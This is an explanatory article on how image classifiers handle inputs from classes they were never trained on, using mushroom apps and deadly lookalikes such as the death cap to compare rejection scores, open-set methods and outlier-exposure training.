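# Safe identification when dangerous lookalikes lie outside the target classes

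## How a classifier names something it was never taught

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. Foragers and hikers use classifiers to identify mushrooms and snakes, and medical researchers build them to sort photographs of skin lesions by diagnosis. The classes on the list are the known classes, for which the developers collected example photographs. They include the target classes, which the system is meant to recognize. In a forager's app, these are the edible species. People also photograph things from unknown classes, which are not on the list.

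A lookalike is a class that closely resembles the target class but lies outside it. A lookalike is known if developers have examples of it to train on, and unseen if they have none. The death cap, *Amanita phalloides*, resembles several mushrooms that people eat, and half of one can hold enough toxin to kill an adult. The question is whether a system can identify edible species safely when its developers have not modeled the death cap and others like it.

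Most classifiers are closed-set, meaning they must assign every input to one of their known classes. This design assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. A photograph enters the model as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each color at each point. Layers of arithmetic turn the grid into a shorter list of numbers, called features, which respond to things like the color of a cap or the texture of gills. The last layer combines the features into one raw score, called a logit, for each known class. Logits can be negative and need not sum to 1, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit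 and dividing each result by the sum of them all.

Training adjusts the classifier's weights so that the correct class gets the highest logit on as many examples as possible. Every training photograph belongs to one of the target classes, so training never rewards the classifier for giving every class a low logit.

Suppose a foraging app's model has three known classes, all edible species, and a user gives it a photograph of a death cap. The model produces logits of 6 for species A, 2 for species B and 1 for species C. Their exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum, 413.5, gives probabilities of 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%. The app reports species A with about 98% confidence. This figure, the largest of the probabilities, is called the softmax confidence.

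That 98% compares A only with B and C. Subtracting 10 from every logit gives −4, −8 and −9, which a photograph that fits all three species badly might produce. The percentages stay the same because the common factor cancels in the division, so any information about a poor match that the overall level of the logits might have carried is lost. With the original logits, adding the death cap as a fourth class with a logit of 9, whose exponential is about 8,103, lowers the probability of species A from 98% to 5%, although neither the photograph nor the score for A has changed.

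At best, the softmax figure is the chance of species A *given that* the mushroom is A, B or C. To get the plain chance of A, one has to multiply by the chance that the mushroom is any of the three, which a closed-set classifier does not estimate. If that chance is one half, 98% becomes 49%. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) describes a competition between the known classes, in which the class that explains the image best can win without being an adequate match.

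More training on the same classes need not help, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. In their example, a model that has learned only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog happens to share some of the features that distinguish trucks from cars. Dogs and trucks are easy to tell apart, but training on only cars and trucks doesn't require a model to learn the difference.

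### A mushroom model without Amanita

Thomas Lumley, in *Recognising when you don't know* (2019), showed this failure with a dataset that many people use to learn machine learning. It describes mushrooms by appearance, smell and habitat, in words rather than photographs. Lumley, a statistician, used xgboost, a program that adds up the outputs of small decision trees, to sort the mushrooms into edible and poisonous. With only two trees, the error rate was 2.2%. He then tried the model on other well-known species. It correctly classified the cultivated mushroom and the field mushroom, which are edible, and the fly agaric, which is inedible, but it classified many examples of the death cap as edible. He noted that there was no simple way to train xgboost to answer "Don't Know".

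Lumley's explanation is that the training data held no Amanita, and the dataset's documentation supports this. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987), the dataset contains 8,124 hypothetical samples of 23 gilled species, all from a field guide's pages on "the Agaricus and Lepiota Family". Amanita belongs to a different family. The coding scheme includes codes for two of its best identifying marks, a cup-shaped base to the stalk and a universal veil, the skin that wraps the whole young mushroom. But R Documentation's *Mushroom*, which lists the values that actually occur, gives only "partial" under veil type and no cup among the stalk roots (about 2,500 records leave the root blank). The death cap grows out of such a cup, but a model cannot learn what a cup means from data in which no recorded mushroom has one.

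The notes to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom Database* (1987) include a rule that classifies a mushroom as edible if it smells of almond, anise or nothing and its spore print is not green. The rule is wrong on 48 of the 8,124 records, an accuracy of 99.41%. A death cap has a white spore print and, when young, only a faint smell of honey, so a forager who enters the smell as "none" gets the answer "edible". Lumley's trees may not have followed this rule, but his model had no examples of either the fly agaric or the death cap, so its correct answer on the fly agaric deserves no more trust than its wrong one on the death cap.

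One response is to lengthen the list. Wagner, Heider and Hattab (2021), in *Mushroom data creation, curation, and simulation to support classification tasks*, point out that a model built on the 1987 records can succeed only on the families those records cover, and they object to teachers using those records to show how simple the task is. Their own dataset covers 173 species from 23 families, Amanita included, and a random forest, another method that combines decision trees, classified its simulated entries without error. But they left out mushrooms without stems, so their data has no correct label for a puffball they photographed in Marburg, and young death caps can be mistaken for puffballs.

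An error rate of 2.2% also counts all mistakes equally, though some harm a forager far more than others. A forager who is told that an edible mushroom is poisonous loses a meal, but one who is told that a poisonous mushroom is edible can die. KQED's *Foraging for Mushrooms?* (2026) reports that wild mushrooms poisoned about 50 people in California during the 2025–26 rainy season, of whom four died and four received liver transplants. If two apps each make ten mistakes in a thousand identifications, both are 99% accurate, even if one rejects ten edible mushrooms and the other approves ten death caps. A cost matrix, a table giving the harm of each possible answer for each possible truth, distinguishes the two apps, and its entries can determine how sure a system must be before it answers.

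### Ambiguous, unfamiliar and lookalike inputs

A system abstains when it declines to give a class. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot determine the right answer, for instance because two known classes overlap. In novelty rejection, the input is too different from anything in the training data.

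In the three-species model, a faded specimen that could be A or B might get logits of 3, 2.9 and 0, which the softmax turns into 51%, 46% and 3%. Here low confidence is the right signal, because the doubt really is about which listed class applies. A photograph of a shoe poses another problem. Its softmax confidence could be anything, but its features may lie far from those of any mushroom, and a measure of distance has some chance of flagging it. (Lumley warns that with many attributes almost every new point is far from the training data, so distance is a weaker guide than it sounds.)

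A death cap that resembles species A produces neither low confidence nor a large distance, because its features lie close to the training examples of A, in a region where every example is an A. Some more elaborate measures of uncertainty have the same problem. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) describes one that makes small changes to a model's parameters and measures how much the predictions change, but acknowledges that it may fail when unknown inputs closely resemble known classes, because the small changes then have too little effect.

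Chen and colleagues call such inputs near-known unknowns and measured how often a classifier accepts them. They used photographs of 200 bird species, put half the species on the list, and had the system reject any image whose softmax confidence fell below a threshold. It accepted 16% of the images of unlisted species, and 44% of those that it classified with at least 90% confidence. Part of that gap is expected because the threshold selects for high confidence, but users are also least likely to double-check high-confidence identifications.

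A mushroom belongs to only one species, so it is inconsistent to be surer that it is species A than that it is none of A's lookalikes. An app that gives species A a 98% chance leaves at most 2% for all the lookalikes, including any its developers had never heard of. In the worked example, no evidence about lookalikes went into that figure.

The philosopher Fred Dretske disputed the corresponding principle for knowledge. He held that a zoo visitor who sees a striped animal in a pen marked "Zebra" knows that it is a zebra without knowing that it is not a cleverly painted mule. He may be right, but death caps are too common under oak trees to be ignored the way a zoo visitor can ignore painted mules.

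The implication does not prove that lookalikes have to be in the training data, because it does not specify how a system should rule them out. Suppose a photograph shows only features that A and the death cap share equally, and nine in ten mushrooms in the area with this appearance are A. The best possible answer is then 90% confidence in A. More photographs of A from the same angle will not improve that answer, but a feature that differs between the two species would. If A had a mark that no other species has, that mark would rule out every lookalike without anyone having to list them.

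### Coverage, false acceptance and AUROC

Researchers study the problem under two names. Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs from unknown ones. Out-of-distribution detection is the broader task of flagging inputs that differ from the training data for any reason, including a change of camera.

| Photograph | What it shows | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
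| 1 | Known class | 99% |
| 2 | Unknown class (a death cap) | 97% |
| 3 | Known class | 95% |
| 4 | Known class | 70% |
| 5 | Unknown class (a shoe) | 40% |

If the system answers only when its confidence is at least 90%, it answers on three of the five photographs. Its coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer, is 60%. It gives one of the two unknowns the name of a known class, so its false acceptance rate is 50%. Raising the threshold to 98% reduces false acceptance to zero, but coverage falls to 20%, and the system leaves two of the three photographs from known classes unnamed.

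AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a score ranks a random known input above a random unknown one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The photographs in the table form six pairs of one known and one unknown, and the known one has the higher confidence in four of them, so the AUROC is 67%. In a real experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. A score that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

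A classifier can have a high AUROC and still accept every dangerous lookalike. In a test with 100 unknown photographs, 98 might show objects such as shoes and score below every known image, while two show death caps and score above every known image. The AUROC would be 98%, but any threshold that accepts even one edible mushroom would also accept both death caps.

Performance also depends on how often unknown classes turn up. *Plant identification in an open-world (LifeCLEF 2016)* (Goëau, Bonnet and Joly, 2025) describes a contest in which systems had to find 1,000 plant species among 8,000 photographs from users of an app. Of these photographs, 3,367 showed something else. The contest used mean average precision, which reaches 1 when the correct photographs for every species rank above all the false ones. The best system scored 0.83 without the unknowns and 0.74 with them. When the organizers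 removed photographs of known species until these made up only a quarter of the total, no system scored above 0.45. Even so, the unknowns were relatively easy to tell apart from the known species. They were hands, animals, garden plants, and 1,546 photographs of species from outside the Western European flora, a choice that excluded plants very similar to the known species.

People who take the lookalike problem seriously hold four main views on how to solve it. The first is that a model that has learned its target classes well enough can already tell them from their lookalikes, given a suitable score for rejecting unknowns. The second is that a model learns only the differences it has examples of, so developers must include lookalikes in the training data. The third is that the system should decide when to refuse to answer based on the harm of each possible error, regardless of its training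 data. The fourth is that identification should not rest on a photograph alone, because the photograph may not capture the deciding features, such as a buried cup, a smell or a spore print.

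## The view that knowing the target classes well is enough

Nobody can list everything that people will photograph. Biologists discover new species every year, and users of a mushroom app also photograph pine cones and plastic toys. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, note that developers can add an "other" class for objects they aren't interested in, but cannot train on every possible unknown object. The alternative is to learn the target classes so well that the system can reject whatever does not fit them, without needing photographs of death caps or any other lookalike.

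Training on examples of what to reject can work less well for classes outside those examples, which also favors this view. In *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) trained networks to reject extra classes. The networks handled those classes well in testing but did worse on unknown classes they had never seen. A developer who trains an app to reject death caps may gain little protection against poisonous species missing from the training examples.

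### Open space risk and OpenMax

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) formalized the idea in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions and gives every point in a region the same label. The training examples are evidence for the labels of nearby points. The space farther away is open space, and open space risk is the risk of labeling points there. Scheirer and colleagues measured this risk as the share of a class's region that lies in open space, and defined open-set recognition as the search for a classifier that keeps both this risk and its errors on the training examples low.

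A closed-set classifier does badly by this measure. With three edible species, it divides the whole space into three regions, so every point is assigned to one of the species, however far it is from any training example. Rejecting inputs with low softmax confidence does not solve the problem, as Bendale and Boult point out, because moving away from the training examples can raise the top logit and therefore the confidence.

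Their remedy, OpenMax, replaces the softmax at the end of a trained network. For each class, it averages the lists of logits from the training images that the network classified correctly, and measures how far each image lies from that average. It fits a curve to the 20 largest distances to estimate when a distance is too large for the class. For a new image, OpenMax lowers the logits of the ten top-scoring classes, lowering a class's logit more if the image lies unusually far from that class's average, and adds the total removed to an extra class called "unknown". It then converts the logits to probabilities and rejects the image if "unknown" wins or if the top probability is too low.

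Suppose the three-species app produces its logits of 6, 2 and 1 for a photograph far from the average for species A, and OpenMax removes 70% of A's logit. A's logit falls to 1.8 and the 4.2 removed becomes the logit for "unknown", which gives "unknown" a probability of 80% and A only 7%. If the photograph is close to the average and A loses 5% of its logit, A has a probability of 96%.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images. Of these, 50,000 came from the 1,000 standard classes of ImageNet (a large collection of labeled photographs), 15,000 came from other classes, and 15,000 were artificial images designed to fool networks. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than the best softmax threshold did. They also proved that OpenMax limits open space risk when distance is measured between lists of logits.

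That proof does not cover close lookalikes, which lie near the training examples and so outside open space. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax probably won't reject unknown classes that are only fine-grained variants of known ones, such as another kind of shark. They also tuned its settings on a sample of unknown images, so the method did not rely on the known classes alone.

### Scores for rejecting unknowns

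Many later methods leave the trained network as it is, compute a score from its output and reject inputs that score too low. Three common scores use only the logits, written here as l₁ to l_K for K known classes:

- Softmax confidence is the largest value of exp(l_k) / Σ exp(l_j), where the sum runs over all known classes.
- The maximum logit is the largest l_k.
- The energy score is log Σ exp(l_j), the natural logarithm of the softmax denominator. (Energy itself is usually defined with a minus sign, so that familiar inputs have low energy.)

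| Logits for A, B and C | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1 | 98% | 6 | 6.02 |
| −4, −8, −9 | 98% | −4 | −3.98 |
| 3, 2.9, 0 | 51% | 3 | 3.67 |

Softmax confidence cannot distinguish the first two rows, but the other two scores can. The last row is the faded specimen that could be A or B. The energy score adds up the support for both species. This suits the task because doubt between two listed species is not evidence of an unlisted one.

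Two other scores use the features, written z, from which the network computes its logits. To compute nearest-neighbor distance, the system stores the features of its training images, all scaled to the same length. The score of a new image is −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, the negative of its distance to the kth closest stored image. If k is, say, 10 instead of 1, a single odd training image can't make a strange input look familiar.

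The residual measures how far an image departs from the directions in which the known classes vary. Even if a network has hundreds of features, the training images may vary mainly along a few combinations of them, which span a subspace. If the columns of a matrix P are perpendicular unit vectors spanning this subspace, an image with features z has residual ‖z − PPᵀz‖, the length of the part of z outside the subspace. With only three features, for example, the known classes might all lie on the plane where the third feature is 0. An image at (3, 4, 2) is 2 units from that plane, so its residual is 2. A large residual is a reason to reject an image, but a death cap whose features lie among those of species A would pass both tests.

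### Accuracy on known classes and rejection of unknown ones

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, made the best-known case that ordinary accuracy on the known classes helps a lot in rejecting unfamiliar ones. On a small network, they compared standard training with softmax confidence and two versions of ARPL, which learns a point for each class to represent everything the class is not. The datasets included handwritten digits, house numbers and small photographs of animals and objects. In each, the network trained on some of the classes and had to reject images from the rest.

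Across methods and datasets, accuracy on known classes and AUROC on unknown ones had a correlation of 0.95. Some of that probably reflects differences in difficulty between datasets, since digits are easy both to classify and to tell apart from other digits. Results on a single dataset, TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, are a better test. Longer training, more varied distortions of the training images and other standard techniques raised accuracy from 64.3% to 84.2%. Together with a switch from softmax confidence to the maximum logit, they also raised AUROC from 68.9% to 83.0%.

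Earlier papers had reported an AUROC of only 57.7% for standard training on TinyImageNet, after just 30 passes through the data. With the improved training, the maximum logit beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. When Vaze and colleagues gave the stronger version of ARPL the same improvements, its average AUROC was within 0.03 percentage points of the maximum logit's. Much of the apparent progress since OpenMax could have come from better training.

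The pattern also appeared on ImageNet, in tests of several families of networks trained on the standard 1,000 classes. The correlation was 0.63 for unknown classes that differed greatly from the known ones and 0.88 for more similar ones. Within one family, the ResNets, it was at least 0.99 for both groups of unknown classes.

They offered two explanations. The first is that more accurate models should be better calibrated, and so less confident about unfamiliar images. A calibrated model is right on, for example, 70% of the inputs to which it gives 70% confidence. But this definition covers only inputs from known classes, so an app can be perfectly calibrated on edible mushrooms and still identify every death cap as an edible species with 98% confidence. The second explanation is that training enlarges the features of images the network classifies easily and keeps those of difficult images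 small. Unknown images tend to resemble the difficult ones, so their logits are low. Softmax discards much of the information about the size of the logits.

#### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues also objected to existing tests in which a model trained on airplanes, cars, ships and trucks had to reject bees and babies, because it could do so using almost any difference between the images. Their replacement, the Semantic Shift Benchmark, includes birds, cars and aircraft as well as ImageNet. A model that has learned to tell 100 bird species apart has seen many examples of how species differ, which may be the best reason to expect it to recognize a new species as new.

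For the birds, they measured how closely each unlisted species resembled its most similar listed one, using 312 labeled attributes such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. The 32 least similar species formed the easy split and the other 68 the hard split. An unlisted aircraft model counted as hard if its manufacturer also made a listed model, and easy otherwise.

With the maximum logit as the score, AUROC was lower for hard unknown classes than for easy ones, falling from 88.3% to 79.3% for birds, from 90.7% to 82.3% for aircraft, and from 78.7% to 72.8% for ImageNet. The bird classifier was 86.2% accurate on its known species, yet a random image of a hard unlisted bird scored higher than a random image of a listed one about a fifth of the time. The unknown classes' resemblance to the known ones mattered far more than how many there were. On ImageNet, raising the number of unknown classes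 from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. Vaze and colleagues themselves warned against relying exclusively on such models in practice.

### The familiarity hypothesis

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes an explanation for both the success of the maximum logit and its limits. A trained network has features that respond to useful patterns, such as a wheel or a wing, and each logit is a weighted sum of them. An unknown object usually activates fewer of these features, so its logits are lower. On this account, the score detects the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

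In one experiment, they trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Images from the known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while images from the other four classes activated about six. In another experiment, they blurred the main object in each image to find which features depended on it. They then examined the unknown image with the lowest maximum logit. The absence of features that normally counted in favor of the predicted class accounted for 6.2 points of the shortfall in its logit, and everything else accounted for 1.3.

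They also tested whether hiding part of a known object makes it look unknown, as it should if the score depends on familiar features. Blurring the known objects did reduce AUROC, from 67% to 54%. An app might therefore reject an edible mushroom half hidden by a leaf and accept a death cap in plain view. The hypothesis also implies that the maximum logit should beat Mahalanobis distance, because the logit gives most weight to the features that matter for each class. Mahalanobis distance is the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features vary. On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit reached an AUROC of 88.3%, compared with 59.7% for Mahalanobis distance.

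Lookalikes are a problem for such a score because they have most of the familiar features. A death cap has a cap, gills and a stalk, and may have the same coloring as species A. If no training example shows a cup at the base, as in Lumley's data, the death cap's cup may have no effect on the logit for A. Dietterich and Guyer compare this to a 1970 experiment in which Blakemore and Cooper raised kittens in surroundings with only vertical or only horizontal stripes. The kittens were later almost blind to lines in the other direction. In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang and colleagues (2024) use the term "familiarity trap" for the tendency to mistake new classes for similar familiar ones with high confidence.

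This is consistent with the correlation that Vaze and colleagues found. A more accurate network probably has more specific features, so fewer unknown objects activate them. But training makes features only as specific as they need to be to separate the known classes, as with the model that learned only cars and trucks.

### COSTARR and other recent results

Newer studies have also found a link between accuracy and rejection. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) found it in models that learn to recognize actions in video from a few examples. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), classifiers that correctly identified 55% to 74% of known seizures were also poor at rejecting unknown types, with an AUROC of 64% for the energy score and 55% for softmax confidence.

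The most favorable result comes from *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026), which tested two models that recognize individual cattle from photographs of their muzzles. Both were more than 99% accurate on known animals and had an AUROC above 99% on unknown ones. At a threshold that accepted only one unknown in a thousand, they identified 94% and 96% of the known animals. Most people find cattle muzzles hard to tell apart, so this is evidence that a model can reject similar unknowns without training on them. But muzzle patterns vary in much the same way across the herd, so the differences that separate known animals from each other also separate them from unknown ones, which isn't guaranteed for mushroom species.

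Later work casts doubt on two parts of the 2021 argument. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that more than 40% of the material in Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet splits overlaps with the standard 1,000 classes, so those tests penalized models for recognizing things they had learned. This finding does not concern the bird, car and aircraft splits. *COSTARR* also reports that softmax confidence had a higher AUROC than the maximum logit in 19 of 20 combinations of five ImageNet networks and four sets of unknown images. The action-recognition study found the opposite, so the better choice seems to depend on the model and the data.

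COSTARR, their own score, starts from the observation that a class gives many features a weight close to zero. Such a feature may respond strongly to an image and still hardly change the logit. To recover this information, COSTARR makes a list of the features followed by the same features multiplied by the weights of the predicted class. It compares this list, C, with μ, the average list for training images of that class, and computes

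score = λ × ½ × (1 + cos(C, μ)),

where λ is the top logit rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. For one class, known images had an average logit of 8.96 and the most confidently misclassified unknown images 8.14. Their average COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.65 and 0.37.

On NINCO, a set of unknown images that researchers checked for overlap with ImageNet, COSTARR reached an AUROC of 90.7% with a large modern network called Hiera-H, compared with 83.5% for softmax confidence. COSTARR's results also weaken the claim that a good classifier is sufficient. On three of the four sets of unknowns, COSTARR with ResNet-50, the least accurate of the five networks, had a higher AUROC than softmax confidence with any of the others. COSTARR computes its score from the known classes alone, so these results are consistent with the broader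 view that knowing the target classes well is enough. However, how a system uses what it has learned can matter more than its accuracy.

Choosing a threshold for the score still requires examples of unknowns. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested COSTARR with ResNet-50 on a mixture of known images and NINCO images. It handled 69% of the images correctly when they set the threshold using one collection of stand-in unknowns, and 63% when they used the hard ImageNet split, overlap included.

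COSTARR might catch some lookalikes that the maximum logit misses. If the app's list also included Caesar's mushroom, an edible Amanita that grows from a cup, the network could learn a feature for cups. That feature would respond to a death cap even if the feature had no weight in the logit for species A.

Dietterich and Guyer tested how much training on other classes helps a network reject unfamiliar ones. They trained a network on ten classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and measured how well it rejected photographs from ten others. Its AUROC was 75.7%. They then trained a network on the same ten classes plus the remaining 80, but still computed the rejection score from the original ten alone. AUROC rose to 88.6%, although none of the 80 extra classes was among those the network had to reject.

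## The view that lookalikes must be part of the training data

People who think developers must train on lookalikes would go further than Dietterich and Guyer did with their 80 extra classes. They would train an app on death caps if it has to reject them. Their central argument comes from probability theory and applies to any method of identification.

### Two explanations for one mushroom

Suppose 95% of the mushrooms that users photograph in a wood belong to an edible species and 5% to a deadly lookalike. The density of a set of features under a species measures how common that appearance is among its members. One find has features with a density of 0.2 under the edible species and 0.4 under the lookalike. Bayes' rule weights each density by the species' share of finds, so the chance that this find is deadly is

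0.05 × 0.4 / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.02 / 0.21 ≈ 9.5%.

The find is typical of the edible species, so a system that models only that species has no basis for rejecting it. The system may correctly calculate that the density under the edible species is 0.2, but that figure is compatible with almost any level of danger. If the density under the lookalike were 0.004 instead of 0.4, the chance that the find is the lookalike would be about 0.1%, and the system cannot distinguish these cases without a model of the lookalike.

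More generally, let p_in(x) be the density of an input x under the known classes, p_out(x) its density under everything else, and α the share of inputs that come from everything else. The chance that x is unknown is

1 / (1 + (1 − α) / (α × LR)), where LR = p_out(x) / p_in(x).

This chance rises with the likelihood ratio, LR, so ranking inputs by the ratio ranks them by risk. The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) implies that, among all rules that wrongly reject a given share of known inputs, the one that rejects the inputs with the highest ratios accepts the fewest unknown ones. Christopher Bishop applied this reasoning to neural networks in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), with oil pipeline monitoring as the test case. Zhang and Wischik set out the argument in its modern form in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022).

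### The assumption inside every rejection rule

Developers rarely know p_out. Bishop suggested treating it as a constant, as if unknown inputs were equally likely to have any appearance. The ratio then depends only on p_in, and the rule becomes to reject whatever is unusual for the known classes. Anyone who uses that rule makes the same assumption, whether they state it or not. According to *FLatS* (2023), most detectors that measure distance from the training data make it too.

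The assumption can make the riskier of two specimens appear safer. The table compares the find above with an edible-looking specimen that slugs have half eaten. The last column replaces the lookalike's true density with a constant 0.01.

| Find | Density under edible species | Density under lookalike | Chance it is deadly | Chance if the lookalike's density is a constant 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
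| Typical | 0.2 | 0.4 | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Slug-eaten | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.5% | 2.6% |

An app that relied on the constant would reject the slug-eaten mushroom first, although the typical mushroom is 18 times as likely to be deadly. Scott and Blanchard (2009) note in *Novelty detection* that such rules can perform arbitrarily badly when the unknown inputs are far from evenly distributed and overlap with the known ones, as lookalikes do.

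Softmax scores also depend on an assumption about unknown inputs. One common score is the entropy H of the probabilities, which is high when the classifier divides its confidence among several classes. Zhang and Wischik show that rejecting inputs with high entropy amounts to setting p_out proportional to e^H × p_in, which makes unknown inputs most common where the classifier is unsure which known class is right. In the three-species app, e^H is about 2.2 for the faded edible mushroom that could be A or B, and 1.1 for the death cap that the app labeled species A with 98% confidence, so the app would reject the edible mushroom before the death cap.

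Zhang and Wischik also discuss an experiment in which a model that had learned the density of CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs from CIFAR-10. Their explanation is that the house numbers have roughly the same average as CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they lie in the middle of its distribution. A lookalike that varies less than the edible species could likewise get a higher density than new photographs of the edible species.

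In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) proved that scoring images by their density is equivalent to training a model to tell known images from uniform random noise. Learning to tell mushrooms from noise teaches a model little about how they differ from other mushrooms. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved more generally that no method can guarantee results better than chance without assumptions about which unknown inputs matter.

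The assumption may not have to come from photographs of lookalikes. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that densities depend on how one measures the input. For example, describing mushrooms by cap area instead of cap diameter changes which mushrooms lie in sparse regions. The likelihood ratio stays the same, because the change multiplies both densities by the same factor. With well-chosen features, the unknown inputs might be close to evenly distributed, and rejecting low densities would then be close to optimal. Järve and colleagues modeled the density of a trained network's features instead of raw pixels. The AUROC was 86.9% with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and the similar but more varied CIFAR-100 as the unknown ones, and 73.1% with the two reversed.

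Defenders of the first view can therefore accept the likelihood-ratio argument and reply that good features make the simple assumption good enough. Li and colleagues tested how well features alone can separate known from unknown images. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and gave a simple classifier the features of both kinds of image, an advantage no real detector has. Even this classifier made many errors on difficult unknown images, because the networks had not learned features that distinguish them from known ones.

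They also used unknown images to choose which directions in the feature space a distance score should use. This raised the score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but for one network they examined closely, the best directions for one collection of unknowns made the score less accurate on others. So images of death caps could help choose which features a system uses, but the same features might not help it detect another poisonous species.

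### Training a network to reject

The simplest way to use such examples is to add a reject class. A network with K known classes gets one more output, and developers label every outside example with it. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that with ideal training, the probability of a known class k becomes

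p(known | x) × p(k | x, known).

The first factor, the chance that the mushroom belongs to one of the listed species, is accurate only if the outside examples have the same distribution as the unknown inputs users will submit.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, object that a single reject class forces dissimilar things into one region of the feature space. The network has to place a death cap near a shoe, however closely the death cap resembles species A. They trained a network on handwritten digits, with letters as the reject class, and then tested it on Devanagari characters. Most of these fell in the reject region, but many overlapped with the digits, and some of those received high probabilities.

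Their alternative, the entropic open-set loss, adds no output. It uses the ordinary loss for images from known classes. For an outside example, the loss is

−(1/K) × Σ log S_k(x),

where S_k is the softmax probability of class k and the sum runs over all K known classes. This is smallest when every class has the same probability. The death cap with probabilities of 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7% has a loss of 3.02, while equal thirds would give 1.10, so training pushes the network toward having no opinion.

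Unknown images tend to produce smaller features than known ones, and Dhamija and colleagues' Objectosphere loss exaggerates this difference. It adds a penalty when the features of a known image are too small, and another when those of an outside example are larger than zero. If a network computes its logits without adding constants, features of zero make all the logits zero and all the probabilities equal. The method also works beyond images. *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) used it to identify 20 amino acids from the light they scatter, with 89% fewer inconclusive results than the entropic loss produced.

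Outlier exposure uses the same penalty for outside examples, multiplied by an adjustable weight w:

loss = −log S_y(x) + w × [−(1/K) × Σ log S_k(x′)],

where x is a known image of class y and x′ is an outlier. The outliers usually come from a large, varied collection of images that need no labels, although, as Salehi and colleagues note, someone still has to gather or curate them. The paper that introduced the method, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), reported that what the network learned from these outliers carried over to kinds it had not seen.

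Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the methods using the same network and the same outliers, a broad collection of photographs called OpenImages. They set each threshold to accept 95% of known CIFAR-10 images. With ordinary training, the network accepted an average of 53% of unknown images over seven test sets. Outlier exposure reduced this to 15%, and a reject class reduced it to 17% when the score was the highest probability of any known class. Since the two methods that used outliers performed similarly, the choice of outliers may matter more than the choice of loss.

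Most of that gain came from unknown images that looked nothing like the known ones. When the unknowns came from CIFAR-100, outlier exposure lowered false acceptance only from 60% to 54%. Using the reject class's probability as the score raised false acceptance to 72%. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unknown ones, outlier exposure did worse than ordinary training, accepting 85% of unknowns instead of 81%.

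### Mixed and generated outliers

In *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (2021), Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues found the same problem with birds, butterflies, cars and aircraft. They trained on some classes from each group and held out others as unknowns. Their outliers came from about two million web images, with everything related to the four groups removed. The table shows the share of unknown photographs that a bird classifier rejected when the threshold accepted 95% of known birds, averaged over three divisions of the classes into known and unknown.

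| Training | Butterflies, cars and aircraft rejected | Unlisted birds rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69% | 22% |
| Outlier exposure | 98% | 21% |
| Outlier exposure with the hardest outliers | 98% | 20% |
| Mixed outliers (cut and paste) | 92% | 27% |

Outlier exposure almost solved the problem of unrelated objects but did not help with unlisted birds. When the researchers mapped the network's features, many unlisted classes lay close to or inside the clusters of listed ones, while the web images lay farther out. Choosing the hardest web images did not help, presumably because even the most confusing images without birds are poor substitutes for images of other birds.

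Their method, MixOE, fills the gap by blending known images with outliers. If m is the known image's share of the blend, the training example and its target are

x̃ = m × x_in + (1 − m) × x_out

ỹ = m × y_in + (1 − m) × u,

where y_in gives 100% to the correct class and u gives equal probability to all K classes. For the three-species app, a blend of 70% species A and 30% bicycle should get 80% for A and 10% for each of the others. Another version pastes a patch of one image onto the other. Training draws a new m each time, so the network learns to lose confidence gradually as an image moves away from the known classes.

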